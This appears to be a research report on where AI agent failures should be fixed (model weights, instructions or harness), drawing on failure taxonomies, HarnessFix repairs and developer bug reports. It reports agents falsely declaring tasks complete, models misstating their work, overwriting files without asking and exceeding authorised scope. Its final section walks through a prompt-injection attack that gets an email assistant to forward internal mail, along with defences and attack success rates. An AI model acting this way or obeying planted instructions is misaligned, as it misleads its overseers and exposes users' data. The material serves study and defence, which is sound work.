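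The attempt to improve accuracy is more relevant to the diagnosis, because every change was a new paragraph in the agent's instructions. Two paragraphs raised the score on the development questions from 109 to 130 of 149 criteria, or 14 percentage points. One of them explained how to interpret ambiguous terms such as "interest", which can be gross or net, and the score rose on the questions that used those terms. On the test questions, the gain was only 1.5 percentage points, well within noise. The development gain was also unreliable, since the next two versions kept both paragraphs, each with a further addition, and met only 113 and 117 criteria.

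If most of this agent's failures could be fixed in its instructions, we would expect better instructions to help more than that. The result is only weak evidence against the diagnosis, because the new paragraphs dealt with ambiguities in the development questions and not with the faults behind the 20 test failures. A direct test would have rerun each failed question with the recommended instruction added, then restored the original instructions and tried a different model. The researchers did neither on the test questions, and they acknowledge that without a control group they cannot separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the whole process.

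Vals AI's leaderboard, which gives some idea of what a different model can do, covers 81 models run with the same default harness, with scores from 9.04% to 65.40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not among them, but later models in the same series scored 51.03% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 53.91% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 58.10% (Claude Sonnet 5.5). These figures come from different questions and stricter marking, so they don't show how many of the 20 failures a newer model would have avoided. They do make it likely that some failures in the policy column could also be fixed in the weights. A better model would not solve everything, since the best score on financial modelling, the category of the Salesforce question, is 34.52%.

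One comparison from the cost-cutting rounds comes close to testing two layers against each other. AloLab told the agent to combine its questions about a document into a single request. The instruction cut costs by 0.4% when placed in a tool description and by 16% when placed in the agent's main instructions. The researchers conclude that the fix depended on the layer, not the wording. This is the right sort of experiment, but they ran each version only once, and the cost of identical runs had varied by up to 17%, so the difference could be chance.

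### A prompt optimiser that finds faults in prompts

AloLab is Alomana's software. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *When Correct Isn't Usable* as a tool for rewriting system prompts, and all four also worked on the finance study. One of the four, Giuseppe Ettorre, is co-founder and chief executive of Alomana, which sells automation to businesses, including financial ones, according to The Next Web's *Italian AI startup Alomana raises €4M*. The company has an interest in finding that clients can repair their agents by changing the instructions. The tool's design also favors that conclusion, because its list of fix levels leaves out the model.

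To guard against this, the researchers used AloLab without modifying it, fixed their rules in advance, listed the analyser's errors and reported that their accuracy gain had disappeared. They also published the verdict on every trajectory, which readers need to work out how much depends on the component field.

Their earlier paper has a more convincing example of a failure that looks like the model's but can be fixed in the prompt. Galeone and colleagues asked a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to solve arithmetic problems and give the answers in JSON, a format that other software can read. With a simple prompt, it got 88.4% of the answers right but wrapped every one in extra formatting marks, so none was usable. After AloLab rewrote the prompt, 87.4% of the answers were both correct and usable. The model's weights did not change, and AloLab had not used the test problems to write the prompt. The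 finance study has no comparable evidence for its 13 policy verdicts.

The finance study covers one agent and nine test questions, and the researchers describe it as an anatomy of this agent's failures, not an estimate of how failures are distributed in general. With 20 failures from seven questions, a few different failures could change the proportions noticeably. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from the study that two thirds of agent failures are in the instructions.

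### Asking about the model last

A practitioner's book, *The Architecture of Intent*, has a similar scheme and the same residual class. Its chapter *Failure Modes and How to Diagnose Them* sorts failures by "fix locus", the artefact that someone has to change. *The Companion Paper* lists this framing among the book's three claims to novelty, although IBM's defect types followed much the same principle in 1992. The chapter opens with a case similar to the lamp refund. An agent pays a refund without checking the cap, and everyone at the review meeting says the model hallucinated. The trajectory shows that the model made the right call and that nobody had connected the check on that path through the software.

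The chapter tells teams to go through seven classes in order:

1. **Spec:** the specification was incomplete or wrong, so rewrite it.
2. **Capability:** the agent lacked a suitable tool, so add one.
3. **Scope creep:** the agent did extra work without authority, so state the boundary.
4. **Oversight:** review failed to catch the error in time, so move or redesign the review.
5. **Compounding:** a small early error grew, so fix its source and add a checkpoint.
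6. **Model-level:** the specification, tools and scope were right and the model was wrong, so add checks, narrow the task, change the model or give the work to a person.
7. **Perceptual:** an agent that works through a screen or sensors misread its surroundings, so make it verify what it sees before it acts.

The order in which a team checks the classes matters because the classes overlap. Suppose the shop's instructions state the $100 limit clearly, the tools work, and the model still pays $250 to an upset customer. A team that follows the list will reach oversight, the fourth class, before it reaches the model, the sixth. Because the error got past the point where a review should have caught it, the team will record an oversight failure and redesign the review. A team that started with the sixth class would find that the specification, tools and scope were right and the model was wrong,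 and would record a model-level failure. Both records would be correct. Nearly every model error that does real damage has got past a review that might have stopped it, so a team that follows the list can end up recording most model-level failures as oversight failures.

The book uses this order because a team can rewrite a specification or move a checkpoint today, whereas a team that blames the model may end up waiting for the next one. That is a sensible way to decide what to try first, but a poor basis for the chapter's claim that most serious failures trace back to gaps in the architecture, for which the chapter gives no figures. A team that asks about the model nearly last will find few model failures even if there are many. The same caution applies to the 13 policy verdicts, since the fixed table also gives priority to faults in the instructions.

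The chapter does offer one test that doesn't depend on the order: if different models produce the same wrong output from the same specification, the specification is probably at fault. *CARE* (2026), a proposal for customer-service agents that learn from their failures, applies the idea more widely. Where feasible, it replays a failure while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently, and it labels failures whose cause it cannot isolate "multi-cause or unknown". Replays take more work than a lookup table, but a team that has run them does not need to decide in advance whether to attribute unexplained failures to the model or the instructions.

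## Coding and multi-agent systems: repairs made outside the model

The finance study assigned 20 failures to layers but never reran them with the recommended fixes. Other researchers have tested such fixes by keeping the model as it is, changing the software around it, and counting how many more tasks succeed. Much of this work concerns coding agents and multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take different roles and send one another messages.

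### MAST's fourteen failure modes

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated why teams of agents often did little better than a single agent. Six expert annotators studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They read trajectories and named the failures they found, without a prepared list of categories. Annotators then labelled the same small batches separately, compared labels and rewrote the definitions where they disagreed. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups.

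| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
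| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The high kappa means that trained people can recognise these modes, but it doesn't mean that knowing the mode is enough to identify the fix. The name of the first group suggests a layer for the fix, but some of its modes could need fixing at a different layer. For example, if an agent disobeys a clear specification, the best fix may be to train the model differently.

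Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models alone will not eliminate these failures. They compare teams of agents to human organisations, which can fail even when every member is competent. To show that design matters, they changed two systems without changing the models.

ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents as executives, programmers and reviewers. Researchers first rewrote the role descriptions so that only senior agents could end a discussion. They also tried a new workflow, replacing a fixed sequence of stages with a loop that continued until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied with the reviews. On a set of 32 programming tasks, ChatDev's success rate was 25.0% originally, 34.4% with the new roles and 40.6% with the new workflow. The new workflow increased the number of successful programs from eight to 13, which could be partly luck, and 19 still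 failed.

The other system, AG2, solved mathematics problems. A new arrangement of agents raised its score by 4.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but by less than one point with GPT-4. So the benefit of a change made outside the model still depended on which model the system used.

### The conjecture and newer models

These experiments could not test the conjecture itself, because that requires better models, but several papers from 2026 provide some evidence. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. With all three models, incorrect checking was the failure mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models therefore still make this mistake, but some make it far more often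 than others. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, similarly found that the pattern of failures depended on both the model and the architecture.

Other evidence concerns how agents interact. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed trajectories on tasks such as medical questions, coding and finance. Most problems arose in correcting errors and reaching a joint decision, rather than from isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases of this kind from a forecasting experiment. In one, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones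 gave a confident probability without checking the evidence they had received.

A designer can prevent the first of these failures by letting agents answer separately. But a model better at defending a correct answer might also prevent it, so the evidence doesn't show that the fix must be in the design.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) makes a stronger structural argument, that three MAST modes (losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps) require a shared process and so do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. This is convincing for lost history, since agents without a shared history cannot lose one, but less convincing for repetition, since a coding agent working alone can get stuck in a loop. Separating agents also creates new failures, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

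The modest form of the conjecture, that some failures depend on how the agents are arranged, therefore looks right. Finding out how much a better model would help still requires varying the model and the surrounding software independently.

### HarnessFix: from a failed trajectory to an edited component

An experiment from June 2026 comes close to doing this, although its agents are not role-playing teams like ChatDev. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, a program that uses language models to diagnose and repair an agent's harness.

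They first studied about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents, of which 45% concerned the harness. They sorted the flaws into seven layers, all outside the model: execution environment, tool interface, context and memory, lifecycle (the control loop), observability (what the system records), verification, and governance. For each layer they listed typical repairs, such as validating a tool's arguments. Isolation and permissions, which fall under the execution environment and governance, are part of the deployment architecture in the four-layer scheme, and most of the rest is part of the scaffold.

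Their main example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web applications. An agent has to request a payment through Venmo. The documentation says that the request must include the other person's email address, but the model leaves it out. The request fails, the harness hides the error and reports success, and the agent declares the task complete. HarnessFix handles such a case as follows:

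1. It divides the trajectory into steps and records what each step changed in the outside world. The payment request changed nothing.
2. It links each step to the earlier information it used and to the rule that triggered it, then finds the prompts or lines of code responsible.
3. It works backwards from the failure, chooses the steps that best explain it, and names the harness layers involved. Here they are lifecycle, verification and observability.
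4. It merges diagnoses from different tasks if they share a root cause, because a single failure may be an accident.
5. It selects suitable repairs, specifies which files it may and may not edit, and writes a patch. In this case the patch must show API errors to the agent and refuse to finish until there is evidence of a payment request.
6. It runs the patched agent on separate validation tasks. It keeps the patch only if the target flaw becomes less common and not too many tasks that used to succeed now fail.

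The model made the first mistake. The repair shows it the error and lets it try again, but doesn't teach it to include the address.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the repaired agents on tasks that HarnessFix had not used for repair or validation. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. The other models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 Plus.

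| Benchmark (number of test tasks) | GPT-5 mini, original harness | GPT-5 mini, repaired harness | Four other models, original harness | Four other models, repaired harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: research questions (60) | 43.3 | 61.7 | 58.9–69.4 | 75.6–84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software bugs (100) | 45.3 | 57.3 | 58.7–62.7 | 68.7–72.3 |
| AppWorld: simulated applications (90) | 36.7 | 43.0 | 50.7–61.1 | 59.6–70.4 |
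| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified: command-line work (34) | 17.6 | 26.5 | 31.4–46.1 | 39.2–55.9 |

Repairing the harness helped every model on every benchmark, although GPT-5 mini's gain on Terminal-Bench was only about three tasks. Replacing GPT-5 mini with another model usually raised the score more. In 15 of the 16 possible comparisons, the other model with the original harness beat GPT-5 mini with the repaired one. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so a larger one had plenty of room to do better, and a larger one may cost more to run. Still, anyone who saw only the first two columns might blame the harness for failures that a different model would have avoided.

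The repairs also went well beyond better instructions. When Chen, Wang and colleagues allowed HarnessFix to edit only prompts, it gained 7.3 points on GAIA instead of 18.4, and no more than one point on AppWorld or Terminal-Bench. Even good instructions can't be expected to make an agent respond to an error message it never sees. For the finance agent, by contrast, most of the verdicts identified the instructions as the problem, but the benchmarks differ too much for one result to refute the other.

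Diagnosis seems to have helped, since the gain on GAIA fell to 7.8 points without it. The strongest automated competitor, Meta-Harness, searches for better harness code using earlier versions, scores and trajectories, without first assigning failures to layers. It scored 2.6 to 5.0 points lower than HarnessFix on the four benchmarks and used 64% to 101% more tokens for its repairs. So a developer can get much of the improvement by trial and error, but knowing which component to edit gives somewhat better results with fewer tokens.

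Three annotators labelled 80 failed trajectories to check the diagnoses. HarnessFix identified the responsible step in 85% of them and scored 86% on a combined measure of accuracy in identifying the responsible layer. Like HarnessFix, the annotators were choosing among harness layers, so this agreement is not evidence that the harness, rather than the model, was at fault.

Automatic diagnosis can be much less accurate on other data. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that located the faulty step in at most 34% of trajectories from one set of hand-crafted agent systems. They point out that capable agents often correct their own early mistakes, so the first error in a trajectory may not be the one that made the task fail.

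Chen, Wang and colleagues used only GAIA to test whether a repair carries over to other models. They took the harness repaired for GPT-5 mini and ran the other four models in it without changing it further. Scores rose by 5.5 to 9.5 points, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 when HarnessFix made repairs for each model separately. They tested each repaired harness only on the benchmark it came from, so the results do not show that a repair made for research questions would help with software bugs, for example.

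### Where developers made the fixes

HarnessFix can only edit the harness, but the developers of a coding agent can sometimes choose where to make a fix. Chen, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) examined what developers choose in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They collected public bug reports for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In the 3,037 reports with enough discussion to analyse, they found 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly.

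A system can fail even when the model's response is correct. In one Gemini-CLI report, the model wrote a valid code-change description that contained backticks. The harness passed the description to the command line, which treated the text between the backticks as a command and removed it from the description.

Two annotators recorded what the model had done in each case and how the developers responded.

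| What the model did | Developers merged a harness change | Developers attributed it to the model | Developers replied, but location of fix unclear | No developer reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 11 | 22 | 24 | 10 | 67 |
| Gave a tool unexpected arguments | 22 | 5 | 28 | 7 | 62 |
| Replied in a format the harness did not expect | 18 | 5 | 17 | 9 | 49 |
| Made a false statement about its work or surroundings | 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 20 |
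| Other | 10 | 2 | 36 | 9 | 57 |
| All | 62 | 39 | 116 | 38 | 255 |

154 of the 255 cases (60%) had no clear decision about where to make the fix. Developers may have fixed some of these bugs without linking the change to the report, so this is not a count of unresolved bugs.

When maintainers decided where a fix belonged, the model's behaviour predicted their decision fairly well. When the model passed unexpected arguments to a tool, they changed the harness in 22 of 27 cases, because a program can check an argument before running the tool. When the model ignored instructions, they attributed the failure to the model in 22 of 33 cases. MAST lists a closely related failure, disobeying the task specification, under system design, so a developer who relied on that heading would often look for the fix in a different place from the agents' maintainers.

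The symptom depends more on the harness. When the model supplied unexpected arguments, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, while the most common result in Gemini-CLI was a retry loop. A user who reports only a crash has described how that harness handles errors, so the developer still needs to know what the model sent.

The column of harness fixes is stronger evidence than the column of bugs attributed to the model, because a merged change is a repair that somebody made, while attributing a bug to the model is only a prediction that better training would fix it. Under the coding rules, any case with a merged change also counted as a harness fix, even if the developers thought the model was at fault as well.

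A user complained that Codex had overwritten changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The user's proposal resembles the payment cap in the lamp refund, but a cap is simpler. A coding agent has to change files to be useful, and a version check can detect that a file has changed but not whether the user wants to keep the change. The failed attempt is some evidence for the developer's view, though it doesn't rule out other checks, such as asking the user before any edit to a recently changed file.

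OpenAI trains the models that Codex normally uses, so it can also wait for a better model. The maintainers of LangChain and CrewAI mostly have to cope with other companies' models. This may be one reason LangChain merged a change that made its parser accept "Not relevant (NO)" as an answer to a yes-or-no question.

### The same symptom with different fixes

Two broader taxonomies from 2026 give each failure more than one label. In March, Shah and colleagues sorted their 385 faults into 34 types and 12 kinds of symptom, and labeled the root causes separately. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was data in a form that another component did not expect, followed by changes in outside software at 21.9%. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered.

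These proportions are better evidence about code than about agents in general. Shah and colleagues sampled closed reports and merged changes to see how each fault was repaired. This excluded any report left open while people waited for a better model. Chen, Chen and colleagues did not require a fix, which helps explain why attributions to the model appear in their study, while Shah and colleagues' root causes include no defects in the weights.

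In October, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, proposed four labels for every failure:

- its source, which may be the agent, something outside it, or an interaction between them
- the mechanism, chosen from 65 types
- the stage of the workflow at which it occurred
- the capability involved, such as monitoring its own progress or carrying out actions

They use an agent that keeps repeating a failed tool call to show why the source of a failure matters. If the agent is ignoring the error message, they recommend retry limits, monitoring and better recovery logic. If the agent's request is valid and the outside service has changed, they recommend tracking interface versions and checking that requests still match the interface. Both cases would go to the same engineer if a taxonomy recorded only the repeated call.

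The source label still does not show whether the fix belongs in the weights or the scaffold. An agent that ignores an error message counts as an agentic failure whether the best fix is a retry limit or further training. When two people independently labelled 150 failures from GitHub, their kappa was 0.71 for the source and 0.65 for the mechanism. This is reasonable agreement, but lower than MAST's. A pilot had reached only 0.3 to 0.4 before the rules were clarified.

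Li and colleagues applied the scheme to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. The papers emphasised planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub failures were concentrated in tools, interfaces and infrastructure during execution. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures had no counterpart in MAST. They warn that the contrast may reflect which failures each source makes visible. This seems likely, because a researcher with a benchmark can see that a plan was poor, while a user filing a bug report usually starts with an error message.

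### When a trained habit yields to instructions

Some failures are harder to assign to a layer. Suppose a new version of a model, working as a coding agent, fails more often than the previous version to mention obstacles such as a missing file. The developer adds instructions to the agent's scaffold, and the omissions become much rarer.

The increase came with the new version of the model, so its cause is probably in the training, but the repair is a reminder in the scaffold. The reminder works because training also made the model follow instructions well enough for a reminder to change its behaviour. A reminder would be less promising for many of the bugs in the first row of the table above, where the model had already ignored an instruction.

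How to classify the omission depends on who is asking. For someone using the developer's own coding agent, the added instructions may be enough. A company that runs the same model in its own software doesn't get those instructions automatically, and it can write similar ones only if it knows about the problem. The developer controls both the scaffold and the weights, so it can use the instructions immediately and try to correct the tendency in a later model, which would help every customer. A useful record would therefore list the weights as the probable cause and the scaffold as the current fix. If the omissions returned when someone removed the instructions, that would confirm the tendency was still in the weights.

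A result from OpenAI shows that changing the model can also be enough. The company tested, without its production safeguards, whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI links GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the way it graded the model's behaviour. A customer might have prevented the same violations without any of those changes by restricting GPT-5.6 Sol's permissions.

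### What a successful repair proves

A successful repair shows that changing a layer is enough to fix a failure, at least for the model and tasks tested, but not that the layer caused it. In the Venmo example, the model left out the email address and the harness hid the resulting error. Patching the harness can make the task succeed, and so might using a model that reads the documentation more carefully.

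The GAIA results roughly indicate how often a failure could be fixed in either the model or the harness. The harness repaired for GPT-5 mini raised that model's score by 18.4 points, but raised the other models' scores by only 5.5 to 9.5. The other models may already have avoided roughly 50% to 70% of the failures that the repair fixed. Alternatively, the repair may have been partly fitted to GPT-5 mini's behavior and worked less well with other models. Results for each task could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether other models, without the repair, solved the same tasks that it fixed for GPT-5 mini.

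Failed repairs are also hard to interpret. Rearranging AG2's agents did little for GPT-4, but the similar test with GPT-4o shows that changes at that layer could help. A failed repair is evidence against the particular change, and a series of serious attempts would have to fail before there was evidence against the whole layer.

A remedy can be sufficient without removing the cause, which matters when a company uses the same model elsewhere. Suppose the shop adds its $100 cap and the overpayments stop. The engineers can reasonably record the payment system as the remedy layer. But if they conclude that the model was never part of the problem, they may connect it to the loyalty-points system without a cap, and an upset customer could talk it into giving away points.

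## Prompt injection: train the model or constrain the system

A team can also make the opposite mistake, treating the model as the whole problem and waiting for a better one. Prompt injection shows how hard it can be to decide whether to fix the model or the system around it. The leaders of OWASP's project, which ranks prompt injection as the top risk, tell developers to build for a model that will be fooled. Meanwhile, model developers have trained their models to resist planted instructions. By September 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1% chance of success against the most resistant model on one demanding test.

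### A stranger's message in the inbox

Suppose the manager of the lamp shop uses an email assistant that can search the mailbox, read messages and send mail. The manager asks it to summarize the morning's messages. One is from a stranger and contains hidden text asking the assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses nearly the same example and notes that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

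The attack works as follows:

1. The assistant's software assembles a text from the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the manager's request.
2. The model responds with a request to read the inbox. The software fetches the messages, including the stranger's, and adds them to the same text.
3. The software converts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers. From this sequence the model computes which token is likely to come next, and repeats the calculation until it has produced an answer or another request for a tool.
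4. If the new tokens form a request to forward the internal messages, the software sends them from the manager's account.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar test, in which the attack succeeds if the agent follows the planted instruction and discloses sensitive information, and fails if the agent just summarises the email.

Markers in the text usually show where the manager's request ends and the fetched mail begins, but the model processes them as tokens, like the rest of the text. Training can teach a model to give the manager's words more authority than the stranger's. Both still go through the same calculation, and no separate part of the model handles commands. A well-trained model will usually tell them apart, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

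### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article argues that likening prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads defenders to expect a complete fix.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the shop's website looks up customers by surname, and its program pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as data, whatever it contains.

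A language model has no equivalent, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'", as David C puts it. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight or try to detect attacks, but these all add a distinction that the technology itself does not make. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can normally repair such a program, but David C argues that they can't fully repair a language model, and therefore prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy".

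The practical advice is to assume that an attacker who controls the model's input also controls its tools. For the email assistant, the worst case is whatever a stranger could do with the manager's search and send functions. David C recommends limiting those functions with ordinary software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant would have no access to the rest of the mailbox while it reads a stranger's email.

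Prompt injection is a good test of whether the name of a class can lead people to fix the wrong layer, because the word "injection" suggests a similarity to SQL injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, an introductory guide, calls the two attacks similar because both send disguised malicious commands to an application. David C reports that many security professionals with web application experience assume the two are alike. That is useful testimony, but it doesn't show how many of them built the wrong defence. A stronger test would describe the same incident to two groups of developers under different names and compare the fixes they proposed.

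The comparison with SQL injection seems to mislead people more about how complete the fix will be than about where to make it. Developers fix SQL injection in the application's code, so one who takes the comparison literally will probably start with the scaffold, for example by putting tags around the stranger's email. David C also recommends such tags, but only to make attacks harder. The mistake would be to treat them as a complete fix and leave the assistant free to send mail to anyone. "Confusable deputy" is a better name for this purpose because it leads people to ask what the deputy is allowed to do.

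### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

One defence, CaMeL, does resemble a parameterised query, although it works on the whole agent instead of the model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL uses a privileged model that handles only trusted instructions and a quarantined model that handles untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the resulting program and enforces rules about what may happen to each piece of data.

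When the manager asks for a summary, the privileged model writes a short program before either model has read the mail. The program fetches the morning's messages, passes them to the quarantined model to summarise, and displays the result. The quarantined model might follow the stranger's hidden text and write a nonsensical summary, but it has no tools and the program has no step that sends mail, so no data leaves the shop.

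This separates the control flow (which steps the agent takes, and in what order) from the data flow (what information passes between them). The stranger's email can affect the data but can't add a step.

Separating the control flow isn't enough if the program has to send something. Suppose the manager says, "Reply to this email with whatever the sender is asking for." The program must read the message, search the mailbox and send a reply, and the search has to depend on what the stranger wrote. A planted instruction could widen the search to confidential messages and put their contents in the reply.

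CaMeL attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may receive it. If an internal message is labelled as readable only by staff, the interpreter can block anything derived from it from being sent to an outsider. This guarantee depends on the labels and rules being correct. If the shop forgets to restrict its supplier contracts, the interpreter will allow them to be sent to outsiders.

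*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places CaMeL in a family of six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result; in the user's own request, it can select a different permitted action |
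| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted text only as named variables, and a model without tools reads the contents | Corrupt the contents of a variable |
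| Code-then-execute (used by CaMeL) | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes the final answer | Influence the first action, but not the wording of the answer |

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is closest to the remedy for SQL injection. The planning model can direct a message to the address in a variable without receiving the address itself. Ordinary software fills in the variable when it makes the call, much as a database inserts a value into a parameterised query. The resemblance ends when a model has to read the variable's contents, for instance to summarise them, because instructions in the contents can still change that model's output.

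The context-minimisation pattern suits agents whose own users may be the attackers. If a customer asks a shop's agent for a price and adds an instruction to offer a large discount, the agent first turns the message into a price lookup. The software then deletes the message, so the model that writes the quote receives only the price.

### What the constraints cost

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on whether it can plan its steps in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the email assistant to lose little in most uses by planning first, since strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. The plan does need some flexibility, because a request like "Tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week" requires an unknown number of emails to people the assistant has yet to identify.

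Other agents lose more. A file-management assistant may have to see the result of one command before choosing the next. An agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at the results and decide to run another query. In the strictest design, the action-selector, developers must anticipate every useful request, which removes much of the reason for using a language model.

Asking a person to approve each action keeps more of the agent's abilities, but it relies on the user to catch attacks. The manager could easily review one outgoing email on a desktop screen, but less easily through a voice interface on a watch. Even a careful reader might miss confidential data encoded in invisible characters, and a tired reader might approve actions without checking them.

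The measured loss of usefulness varies widely between defenses. Sankar and colleagues' blanket ban on changing records reduced their agents' success on harmless tasks by about three quarters. Task Shield checks during a run whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that, with Task Shield, attacks succeeded 2.07% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while the agent scored 69.79% for usefulness. Task Shield therefore keeps the agent much more useful than a blanket ban does, but some attacks still succeed.

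Designs from 2026 extend the approach to agents that keep information between requests. If the manager asks the assistant to save notes from the inbox on Monday and act on them on Friday, text planted on Monday could take effect on Friday. *SPA* (2026) requires a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. Saved results keep their confidentiality and integrity labels, and the planning model never receives their contents. Its test set, AgentDojo-MQ, adds requests that build on one another, which reveal both delayed attacks and the usefulness lost under strict enforcement.

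### Training the model to rank its instructions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues group prompt engineering and adversarial training as "LLM-level" defences, although prompt engineering changes the scaffold and adversarial training changes the weights.

Developers train models to follow an order of authority in which the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from third parties has no authority of its own. OpenAI uses adversarial training to make this order hold under attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker called GPT-Red produces malicious instructions, and training makes the model more resistant to them while preserving its ability to do legitimate work. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. These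 tests also use GPT-Red, so they may overstate the resistance of a model trained against it.

In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed them.

Google reached a more cautious conclusion. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adversarial training made Gemini more resistant without a noticeable loss on other tasks, but was not enough on its own. Google also tests successive versions of Gemini with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's defences. These attacks have beaten many published defences that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks.

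The most useful figures for comparing companies come from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. It consists of about 1,800 attacks that people devised in public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make agents steal or destroy data, take over systems or move money. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

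| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%. Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

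Safeguards outside the weights may account for part of the lower rates. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards designed for prompt injection, but with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers, which sometimes redirect a request to an older model. It tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and the public versions of other companies' models may also have had safeguards. The redirected requests don't explain Fable 5.1's result, because attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in the runs it handled itself (four of 5,471) as in those that went to the older model (one of 1,653).

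An earlier comparison by Anthropic separates the two layers better. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each web-browsing environment, first against the model alone and then against the model with safeguards.

| Model | Model alone | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

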